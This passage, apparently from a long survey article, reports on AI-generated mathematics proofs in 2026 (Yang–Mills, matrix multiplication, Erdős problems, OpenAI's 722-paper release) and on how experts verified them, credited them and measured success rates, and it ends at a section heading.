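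When Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the theory in 1954, it had an obvious defect, because it seemed to predict a charged particle with no mass, which nobody had observed. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier and didn't publish them for this reason. Yang recalled at 96 that he and Mills had published partly because the theory was so beautiful.

The Clay problem has two parts. The first is to prove that the quantum version of the theory exists. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, their description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten explain that in quantum mechanics a particle's position and velocity are operators, and the order in which operators are multiplied matters. A quantum field has operators throughout space and time, and multiplying those at neighbouring points tends to give infinite answers. Physicists have procedures for removing the infinities and use them to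 predict experiments very accurately, but that doesn't prove that the procedures describe a consistent mathematical object. The second part, the "mass gap", is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero, which would remove the defect that troubled Pauli.

OpenAI's internal model proved the first part for the pure theory, which contains force carriers but no matter such as quarks, in the four dimensions of space and time. Mathematicians had previously built theories of interacting quantum fields rigorously only in two and three dimensions. The mass gap was still open in late November. OpenAI announced more ambitious results at the same time. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the pure theory as a subproblem of work on quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and on completions of the Standard Model.

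OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts to assess before its release. The chair is David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. The other members are Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the Clay description. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions match the standard ones in physics and mathematics and whether the Lean proof agrees with the written one.

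On 25 November the committee reported that the proof was valid but that OpenAI's formal theorem had been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Theories of particles that never interact also satisfy the usual axioms for a quantum field theory, so a proof that some theory satisfies them might have nothing to do with the strong force. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. This work required specialists who know what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory", and it is the best example so far of what people still have to do after the kernel accepts a proof.

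Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. They didn't accuse the company of copying or say that the omission affects the proof. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's version would overestimate how much of the model's construction was new.

The committee itself drew criticism for withholding OpenAI's material while it checked the first proof. Its members defended a short, fixed delay, saying it lets them publish a result together with an explanation of what it establishes. However, they agreed that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't also set it, and proposed an open discussion under a professional society. In the meantime, they released everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed and with a list of the problems they already knew about.

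### Local smoothing: waves, beams and needles

Another proof in the 26 October announcement concerns ordinary waves. Suppose a wave fills a spherical shell one metre in radius and one centimetre thick, and travels inwards. When it reaches the centre, its height is about 100 times greater, because the same energy now fills a far smaller space. It stays there only about as long as it takes to travel one centimetre, so its average height over a longer period is much lower than its peak.

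The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is about how much this averaging must help. To measure a wave, mathematicians raise its height to some power p, average over space and take the p-th root, so a larger p gives more weight to spikes. A focus of width δ lasts for a time of about δ, so averaging over one unit of time as well as over space multiplies the peak measurement by about δ^(1/p), which is about 0.32 when δ = 0.01 and p = 4. The conjecture is that a focusing shell is essentially the worst case when p is at least 2n/(n − 1) in n dimensions, or at least 3 in three dimensions.

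A wave can also consist of many narrow beams that point in different directions. If the beams could overlap almost completely for a long time, the wave would stay concentrated and averaging would hardly help. Local smoothing therefore limits how tightly the beams can overlap, which connects it to the Kakeya conjecture, an old problem about needles. A set in the plane can contain a needle of length one pointing in every direction and still have zero area. The conjecture says that in any number of dimensions, such a set must still have full dimension, so in three-dimensional space it can't be as thin as a surface.

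Elias Stein's restriction conjecture limits how strongly waves can concentrate if they all have the same wavelength but travel in different directions. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies the restriction conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture, so the new proof settles all three in every dimension.

These were central problems in analysis. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in July 2026 largely for proving the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions with Joshua Zahl, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. OpenAI's release of 372 groups of results on 6 October included two more papers on the conjecture. One, dated 23 September, proved a stronger version in three dimensions, and the other, dated 24 September, proved the conjecture in four. The local smoothing proof, which covers both, came less than four weeks later.

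OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) says that its models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean by the next day. That spring, it had taken about a month to get the unit distance disproof into Lean. For a result like this one, most of the delay now comes from the time people need to understand the argument, and little comes from formalization.

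OpenAI tried to speed up that part by giving each of its main October announcements a team of outside "shepherds". Those announcements also included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science. According to DoNews, the teams read and verify the proofs, write explanations that people can follow, check the citations to earlier work and decide how to release the material. This procedure is more careful than the one OpenAI used in September, but not everyone was satisfied with it, and the Hindustan Times ran a November article headlined *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The shepherds also can't resolve the objection in the Fields medallists' declaration, because they start work only after a company has chosen its problems and solved them first.

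### Matrix multiplication: an exponent of 9/4

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two matrices, each with n rows and n columns, combines each row of the first with each column of the second. The answer has n² entries, and each entry needs n multiplications, so the method needs n³ multiplications in total.

The school method multiplies two 2 × 2 tables with eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A large n × n table can be cut into four blocks, and the same trick works on the blocks, then on the blocks inside them and so on. Each time n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so it grows like n^2.81, since 2^2.81 is about 7. Decades of further work reduced this exponent to about 2.37. It can't fall below 2, because a computer has to write down all n² entries of the answer,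 and many researchers expected the true value to be exactly 2.

OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Maier explains that the proof came in two parts. In October, OpenAI published a faster method, which shows that the exponent is at most 9/4. On 24 November, it released a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean.

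Here is what the exponents mean for tables with a million rows and a million columns, ignoring the constant factors that multiply each count:

- The school method takes (10⁶)³ = 10¹⁸ operations.
- An exponent of 2.37 gives 10^(6 × 2.37) = 10^14.22, or about 166 trillion operations.
- An exponent of 2.25 gives 10^(6 × 2.25) = 10^13.5, or about 32 trillion operations.
- An exponent of 2, which the lower bound rules out, would give 10¹², or one trillion operations.

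Ignoring constant factors, the new method is therefore about 5 times (10^0.72) faster than the old record, even at this enormous size. If its constant factor is more than about 5 times as large as the old one, it is slower for these tables. The methods behind the 2.37 exponent already had constants far too large for practical use, so the discovery is unlikely to make software faster soon. Its importance is theoretical. Inverting a matrix and computing its determinant have the same exponent as multiplication, so the result also settles how the number of steps grows for those tasks.

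The two parts are very different achievements because proving that a faster method exists requires finding one, whereas a lower bound has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists have few techniques for proving lower bounds. This one also contradicted what many of them believed, as the unit distance disproof had done in geometry.

Outside researchers have also proved the result for the faster method again for themselves. This protects against a mistake in the original write-up and shows that people outside OpenAI can work with the idea. Confidence in the lower bound rests mainly on the Lean proof.

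### Aaronson–Ambainis: when quantum computers can't be much faster

The last of the five results came from a startup, Physical Superintelligence, in early November. It concerns how many times a computer must read its data to answer a question. Quantum computers sometimes need far fewer reads than classical ones. For example, they can find the hidden period of a repeating list with exponentially fewer reads. But a random list almost never has a hidden period. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that exponential savings always depend on this sort of structure, and in 2009 they proposed a conjecture that would prove it for yes-or-no questions.

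If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The influence of a bit measures how much the polynomial's value typically changes when the bit flips. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies substantially from one input to another, at least one bit must have a fairly large influence. The conjecture requires substantial variation because a polynomial that barely varies may have no influential bit. The average of a million bits is an example, but it is very close to 1/2 for nearly every input, so a classical computer can estimate it without reading any of them.

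The conjecture implies the limit on quantum computers because a classical computer can repeatedly read the most influential bit and substitute its value into the polynomial. Each substitution leaves a polynomial of no higher degree, so the same step can be applied again. The influences of all the bits add up to no more than the degree, and each read removes, on average, the influence of the bit that was read. The conjecture guarantees that this influence is fairly large each time, so the number of reads is at most some fixed power of T. When the process ends, the polynomial is nearly constant for most inputs, and the classical computer can approximate the quantum computer's answer.

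For example, if the quantum computer needs 20 reads and the fixed power is 3, the classical computer needs at most about 8,000 reads. With an exponential gap, it would need 2²⁰, or about a million.

The theorem doesn't rule out smaller speed-ups, or larger ones on exceptional inputs. It also covers only the number of reads, not the time spent calculating between them, so it doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which exploits a hidden period. The restriction to yes-or-no questions is necessary because *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (2022), by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, showed an exponential saving on random inputs for a problem whose answer is a longer string of bits.

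Physical Superintelligence used its own research system, which ran an Anthropic model not available to the public. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. That is fast for a problem that had been open for well over a decade, but the figure covers only the successful run.

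The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through it and understood it. He is especially well qualified to judge, since he is one of the two people who posed the problem. There was no long dispute over what the formal theorem meant, because its main ingredients are polynomials, bits and averages.

### Disclosure, autonomy and understanding compared

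| Result | Human part in the search | What the developers made public | Outside checking and understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff chose the target after a rumour, moved agents and passed insights between groups | Written proof, Lean proof, numbers of agents, hours and tokens, estimated cost | Dispute over the formal statement; the strategy has known human origins |
| Yang–Mills | Not clear how far people guided the model | Written and Lean proofs, through the committee | Five experts accepted it after writing stronger tests |
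| Local smoothing | Not clear how far people guided the models | Written and Lean proofs, dates of discovery and formalization | A team of outside experts is responsible for explaining it |
| Matrix multiplication | Not clear how far people guided the models | Faster method in October; lower bound and Lean proof in November | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | People built the research system; their part during the run is not clear | Proof, Lean certificate, length of the run | Experts, including one who posed the problem, report understanding it |

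The Navier–Stokes result has the most detailed account of how the agents worked, and also the worst dispute over credit. OpenAI published its dates, prompts and data policy partly because Buckmaster had challenged it, and those details let outsiders see that its staff had redirected the search several times. A proof can be called "AI-generated" even with that much human direction, so the same description of the Yang–Mills, local smoothing and matrix multiplication proofs could mean anything from a single prompt to a week of active management.

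How well people understand a proof depends more on the argument than on the fame of the problem. Experts absorbed the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within weeks, but their understanding of the results on fluids varies from one result to another. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the three results of 20 November from most to least "digested". The blow-up of the Euler equations without a force comes first, because Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof in addition to a Lean proof. The generalised Riemann hypothesis comes last.

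## Long lists of solved problems: the Erdős collection and OpenAI's releases

AI systems have also settled hundreds of problems that few people outside a specialty have heard of. Many are in two public lists, the website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects Erdős's problems and a repository of 722 papers that OpenAI opened on 6 October 2026. A long list is harder to attribute to luck than a single proof, and it shows which fields the systems can work in. But it isn't a controlled test, because nobody has to choose the problems in advance or report failed attempts.

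### The record on Bloom's website

Bloom began his list in early 2023 because he found it hard to track which of Erdős's problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He started with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025. A year later the list had 1,217, of which 565 were solved and 652 open.

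Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. This is the closest thing to a baseline from before AI systems were contributing, although some of the 111 had been solved long before and someone had only rediscovered the solution. The totals since then don't show how many problems AI has solved, because they don't separate people's solutions from AI's and because a problem may already be solved when it is added to the list.

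Even for a single problem, the credit can be hard to divide. In early January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used a second AI system, Aristotle, to certify the proof, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, used ChatGPT to write it up. The solution came from the model, but people chose the problem and arranged the checks. They had also learned that the model made little headway if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

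The website records successes like this one but not failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. The remaining problems also get harder over time because the easiest are solved first, so a model that never improved would solve fewer each month.

Some mathematicians are also pulling back from the Erdős problems. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen of them, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI can now solve them, and Terence Tao has stepped away from the site's community. With fewer experts trying, an AI solution to one of the remaining problems will be weaker evidence that people couldn't have solved it.

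### Solutions that were already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Weil deleted the post.

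The mistake came from misunderstanding the word "open", which on the website meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. He could easily have missed a solution to an obscure problem from one of Erdős's more than 1,000 papers. Finding the existing solutions was useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature, not at proving theorems.

Barreto and Price made the same mistake two months later. On Christmas morning they posted a proof of problem 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own and that no person had solved before. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

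The distinction between new and old solutions was clearer in later reports. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the website listed as open. The team reported four new solutions and, separately, nine old ones that people had forgotten. More than two-thirds of the problems it resolved therefore already had an answer, and including them would have more than tripled its count of new solutions.

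OpenAI changed its practice as well. It had outside mathematicians verify the unit distance disproof in May and published Lean proofs with its August results. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new, so a claim about an obscure problem still depends on a literature search.

### Forgotten problems and famous ones

Bloom hoped from the start that modern techniques would clear away the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. AI systems have been doing much of this. Until May 2026, hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models produced most of the new results. This surprised Bloom, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were also working on the list. Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave the solution to a fresh copy to criticise, and repeated this until the result looked workable. He says he doesn't understand enough mathematics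 to verify the results himself, so Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could.

If such a method solves a problem, the most likely explanation is that nobody had thought much about it recently. Even so, a result of this kind isn't necessarily minor. Problem 1196 is about how large, in a certain sense, a collection of whole numbers can be if none of them divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Price and Barreto's work on it led to a joint paper with Tao and other established mathematicians.

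Problems 90, 146 and 183 are at the other end of the range. Problem 90 is the unit distance problem, and OpenAI's models settled the other two in August. Problem 183 is the easiest to explain. It concerns a set of points in which every pair is joined by a link in one of k colours, and how many points there can be before some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. The limit is two points with one colour and five points with two colours.

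The limit at least doubles with each new colour, because you can join two copies of a colouring that works by linking every point of one to every point of the other in the new colour. Any triangle with corners in both copies has two sides in the new colour and one in an old colour, so its sides can't all be the same colour. With k colours you can therefore always have at least 2ᵏ points.

The largest possible number of points, f(k), also has a simple upper limit. We can pick any point and group the others by the colour of their link to it. Two points in the red group can't have a red link between them, because it would complete a red triangle. The same holds for every colour, so each group uses only k − 1 colours and has at most f(k − 1) points, which gives f(k) ≤ k × f(k − 1) + 1. Starting from f(1) = 2, the limits are 5, 16, 65 and so on. For ten colours, these two arguments put the answer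 between 1,024 and 9,864,101.

Mathematicians had improved on both, but they still didn't know whether the growth was exponential, like 2ᵏ or 10ᵏ, or faster than any exponential. OpenAI's model proved that it is faster. The question can be stated without specialised vocabulary and is central to its field, so it hadn't stayed open because nobody had looked at it.

Problem 146 is a conjecture about networks that avoid a given pattern. It gives an upper limit on how many links such a network can have if the pattern is sparse in a particular sense. The model found counterexamples. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloom called the August results "big news" and rated them above the unit distance disproof.

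### Ten results in August

Two of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 concern Erdős problems, and one of those two covers both problem 146 and problem 180. All ten came from an internal version of the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Several of the others also answer their question completely. One concerns groups, which describe sets of symmetries mathematically. A group is "sofic" if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate its structure. Every group anyone had examined since 1999 was sofic, and the model constructed one that isn't. It also disproved Alain Connes's 1980 conjecture that, for one rigid class of groups, a related algebraic object uniquely identifies each group. Infinitely many different groups share the same object.

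In another result, the model proved Ehrhart's volume conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only point inside them with whole-number coordinates. Ehrhart conjectured that the largest possible volume of such a shape in n dimensions is (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, which is 4.5 when n is 2 and about 10.7 when n is 3. In the plane, the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has the maximum area of 4.5.

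Other results improve on what was known without fully solving the problem. For example, the model found new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space, but these don't determine the exact density. OpenAI acknowledged the difference, writing that each result either resolves its problem or makes substantial progress on it. A count of "problems solved by AI" should still separate full solutions from partial progress.

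According to OpenAI, people contributed after the search. The model generated the mathematical arguments, and staff used the same model to turn them into 249 pages of manuscripts. The model then formalized each argument in Lean with help from staff, who take responsibility for the correctness of the results. OpenAI argued that listing human authors on a proof generated entirely by an AI system would be misleading. Its cost estimate of roughly $2,000 excludes the work done after the search and the failed attempts.

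Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, was unusually well placed to judge one of the ten. The problem concerns two players who answer a referee's questions and can't talk to each other. If their best strategy wins one round with probability 0.9, they win 100 separate rounds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the referee asks all 100 pairs of questions at once, the players may do better by coordinating their answers across rounds, and better still if they share entangled quantum particles. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of winning every round still falls towards zero at a polynomial rate or faster, where a polynomial rate could mean halving each time the number of rounds doubles. The model proved that it falls exponentially, which means halving after every fixed number of extra rounds.

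Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the proof starts where his own paper left off and overcomes the limits of his strategy using techniques that operator theorists probably know. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. He was in awe of the result but disappointed by the paper, which has pages of routine setup and then presents the crucial step in its fourth section as if it were obvious. He presumed that the proof was correct because it had been checked in Lean, but he couldn't tell why anyone would have thought of the approach or what else it might be used to prove.

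### What OpenAI released in October

The October release was much larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI organised the 722 papers into 372 groups of results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues part of the release and lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. One combinatorics group is titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors". That result would leave only 6 and 7 as possible answers to the problem of colouring the plane.

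Most of the groups aren't counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. They also give the best overall summary of the release, as it stood on 10 October:

| | Share of the 372 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions, according to OpenAI | 63% | 234 |
| Special cases only | 27% | 100 |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 |
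| Prompt and summary of the model's reasoning published | 3% | 10 |

The last two rows overlap with the first two, and about a tenth of the groups are neither full solutions nor special cases. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. In the meantime, the repository carried a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues add that 14 more proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. That makes 17 corrections in four days, when experts had hardly begun to read the papers. Those without Lean proofs could turn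 out to contain many more errors.

The three withdrawals also show why the 372 results aren't all independent pieces of evidence. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is a more important example. It asks whether some algorithm can decide, for every equation of the same general sort as y² = x³ − 2 (which has the solution x = 3, y = 5), whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers. The release includes a 62-page proof that none exists for fractions either, but the proof depends on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either would undermine the proof.

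As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the groups with complete Lean proofs match the original problems. Some of these statements are quick to check. For example, the release proves a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines of Lean and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

### The success rate

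Because the number of attempts is public, readers can calculate a success rate. Counting all 372 groups as successes gives 372/4,000, or 9.3%, but that includes groups that cover only a special case and so don't solve their problem. Counting only the 63% that OpenAI considers full solutions, about 234 groups, gives 5.9%. Counting only the groups with complete Lean proofs, about 156, gives 3.9%, though some of those may be special cases.

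These figures are much more informative than anything OpenAI gave with its August results, but they describe 4,000 problems that OpenAI chose. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the repository includes statistics on the number of problems OpenAI attempted. A list of the failures would be more useful, because it would show whether the model failed mostly on famous conjectures or in particular fields. At least one result, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the others.

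Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They take the 45% from a social media post by Elliot Glazer and don't explain the drop. OpenAI may have first picked problems that looked within reach for the earlier announcement, or spent more on each one, so the lower rate on a broader collection doesn't show that the model got worse. Without the list of problems behind the 45%, there is no way to know which of these happened.

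Attempts on Bloom's list have had lower success rates. Google DeepMind produced four new solutions from 700 problems, a rate of 0.6%. Another DeepMind team's agent settled nine of 353 formal statements, a rate of 2.5% at best. The October model was newer and stronger, but it also worked on different problems, so its higher rate reflects both progress and the selection of problems.

The release also allows a rough cost estimate. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months a hard problem can take. However, the estimate could easily be wrong, because failed attempts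 may run longer than successful ones.

Dent reported that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so nobody managed the search as OpenAI's staff had for Navier–Stokes. Outsiders can check this for ten problems using the published prompts, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account for the other 362 groups.

### The Unique Games proof

Of these results, a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games conjecture drew the most attention from computer scientists. A unique game is a puzzle in which you give each point of a network one of k colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by colouring one point, following the rules from link to link, and starting again with a different first colour if you reach a contradiction. In a connected network, this takes at most k tries.

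The method fails if even the best colouring breaks 1% of the rules, because any link you follow may be one whose rule is broken. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell such a puzzle from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1% of the rules. NP-hard means that an efficient method would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

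The conjecture matters because it would set limits on many other tasks. One is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than that is NP-hard.

On 11 September, friends messaged Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games conjecture, about a rumour that OpenAI had a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, started reading it the night it was released and sent her impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson.

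Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. She compared the paper to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations are irrelevant. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask Astra to assemble basic claims about the construction from statements scattered throughout it. She called the central construction, a recursive code unlike those specialists normally use, "alien craziness", and she suspects a more natural proof may exist. But she also thought people had a lot to learn from the proof, and she had always believed the conjecture, which many of her colleagues doubted.

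### Other specialists' reactions

Aaronson called 6 October one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics, and his favourites include two problems he had cared about for decades. One is how many fewer times a quantum computer can need to read its data than a classical computer that uses randomness, for yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible input. If the quantum computer needs T reads, the classical one may need up to T raised to a fixed exponent. In 1998 people knew only that the best exponent was between 2 and 6. Recent work had narrowed it to between 3 and 4, and the new paper shows that it is essentially 4.

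The other, which he posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, is whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any given operation if it could consult the right table of yes-or-no answers. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, but the model proved that it is yes. However, the proof does not show how to construct the table efficiently, and the possible applications depend on doing so.

The results on his list also vary widely in practical value. Two of the papers give methods for multiplying whole numbers and computing Fourier transforms, a basic tool of signal processing, in fewer than about n log n steps, a barrier dating from the 1960s. But they only replace log n with a power of log n whose exponent is 0.999 followed by many more nines, an improvement too small for any user to notice. Many of his colleagues had been getting close to proving another result on the list, a limit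 on what certain shallow quantum circuits can compute. In such cases, the model may have been only months ahead of the experts.

Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who described the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as a strong result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". They also note that the paper presents its contribution modestly, as a new sieve and a way to make two existing methods compatible.

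Before the October release, OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. In its announcement, OpenAI partly anticipated the complaints about presentation. It committed to better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, set up procedures for revising the papers, and promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. Less than three weeks later, "shepherds" accompanied OpenAI's main announcements on 26 October, but they covered only a handful of results, whereas the earlier release had 372 groups.

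## Tests on problems that people have already solved

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems behind its October release, and nobody knows how many of them anyone could solve. Tests that use already solved problems avoid this difficulty. Until recently, most such tests used contest problems or questions with short answers. In February 2026, the mathematicians behind First Proof began setting problems from their own unpublished research instead.

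### Contests and short answers

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google officially entered and had its result certified, while OpenAI tried the same problems on its own. The olympiad also allows a direct comparison with human contestants, who are all under 20. According to the newspaper Dawn, about 10% of them won gold medals and five got full marks, so the best contestants outscored both models.

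Abouzaid and colleagues call contest questions an artificial domain that doesn't reflect how researchers do creative mathematics. The original FrontierMath test, from the research group Epoch AI, covers subjects much closer to research. It has several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. But every answer is a whole number or a formula, so that a computer can mark it, and a solver can therefore succeed without a proof. If you were asked for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers, you might notice that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, guess 1,000² and get full marks.

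Questions that a computer can mark are also convenient for training models, so scores on them may rise faster than the ability to write proofs. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, while the public could see only 12 examples when First Proof began.

### The first batch: an informal week in February

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions and posted their own proofs in encrypted form. Anyone could attempt the questions until the proofs became public just over a week later. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger projects, and many weren't important enough to publish separately.

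Question 6 is about "ε-light" groups of points in a network. If each point is given a number, each link contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A group is ε-light if the links inside it never contribute more than a fraction ε of the network's total, whichever numbers are chosen. In a network of 100 points that are all linked to each other, a group is 0.1-light if it has at most 10 points, which is ε times the number of points. The question was whether every network has an ε-light group that is at least some fixed fraction of that size.

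The organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro and two versions of GPT Pro, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about. They then gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think one attempt at each question, with no follow-up. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but that only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct.

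Even this small score needs a correction for contamination, because a nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed. A sketch of the proof for question 1 had also leaked through an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who set the question, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps. Daniel Litt had expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions.

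The AI companies reported better results from systems the public couldn't use. OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model solved questions 9 and 10 first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as its training continued. On 14 February, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, the company had withdrawn its claim about question 2 but stood by the other five.

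First Proof's rules forbade human mathematical input, and OpenAI's attempts probably didn't meet that standard. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts. OpenAI said the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. The five solutions are therefore evidence of what the model could do with some expert guidance, and it isn't clear how many it would have found alone.

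Google DeepMind was stricter with Aletheia, its mathematics agent. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the questions unchanged, ran two versions of the agent on different base models, and passed the output through a fixed checking prompt. Nobody intervened while the agents worked. The team then used its own expertise to choose the better of the two answers to each question. The experts it consulted, some of them partly affiliated with Google, judged six of the chosen answers correct by majority.

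Neither version did that well alone. One answered four of the ten questions correctly and the other answered five, and their results differed on three questions. Neither version answered four of the questions, either reporting that it had found no solution or running out of time. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to withhold doubtful answers because they think many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for fewer wrong ones.

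Question 7 shows the agents' best work and one way they could go wrong. It had been an open problem in a book by Shmuel Weinberger, one of the organisers, until he and two colleagues solved it. One version of Aletheia found a proof that all three experts accepted, using more than ten times as much computation as the team had seen on earlier problems. The other version argued that if a symmetry of a space pairs up all its points, a certain number attached to the space must be even. This is true for suitably finite spaces, but the agent hadn't shown that its space was one of them.

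That error was hard to spot. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the flawed proof to test an AI checker. The researchers first had to remove a second argument that depended on the bad one and state an assumption that specialists take for granted, because the extra argument or the missing assumption could have diverted the checker from the real mistake.

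On question 8, five of seven experts accepted Aletheia's proof. The other two reported no errors but thought it left out too much detail. All seven agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how complete a proof must be for a journal to accept it with minor revisions.

OpenAI's five questions and Aletheia's six together cover eight of the ten, but Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences credits the AI systems collectively with at least six. The organisers had no formal grading process and found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also often couldn't tell how much people had guided the models, so for the second batch they decided to run the systems themselves.

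### The second batch: thirty referees and four systems

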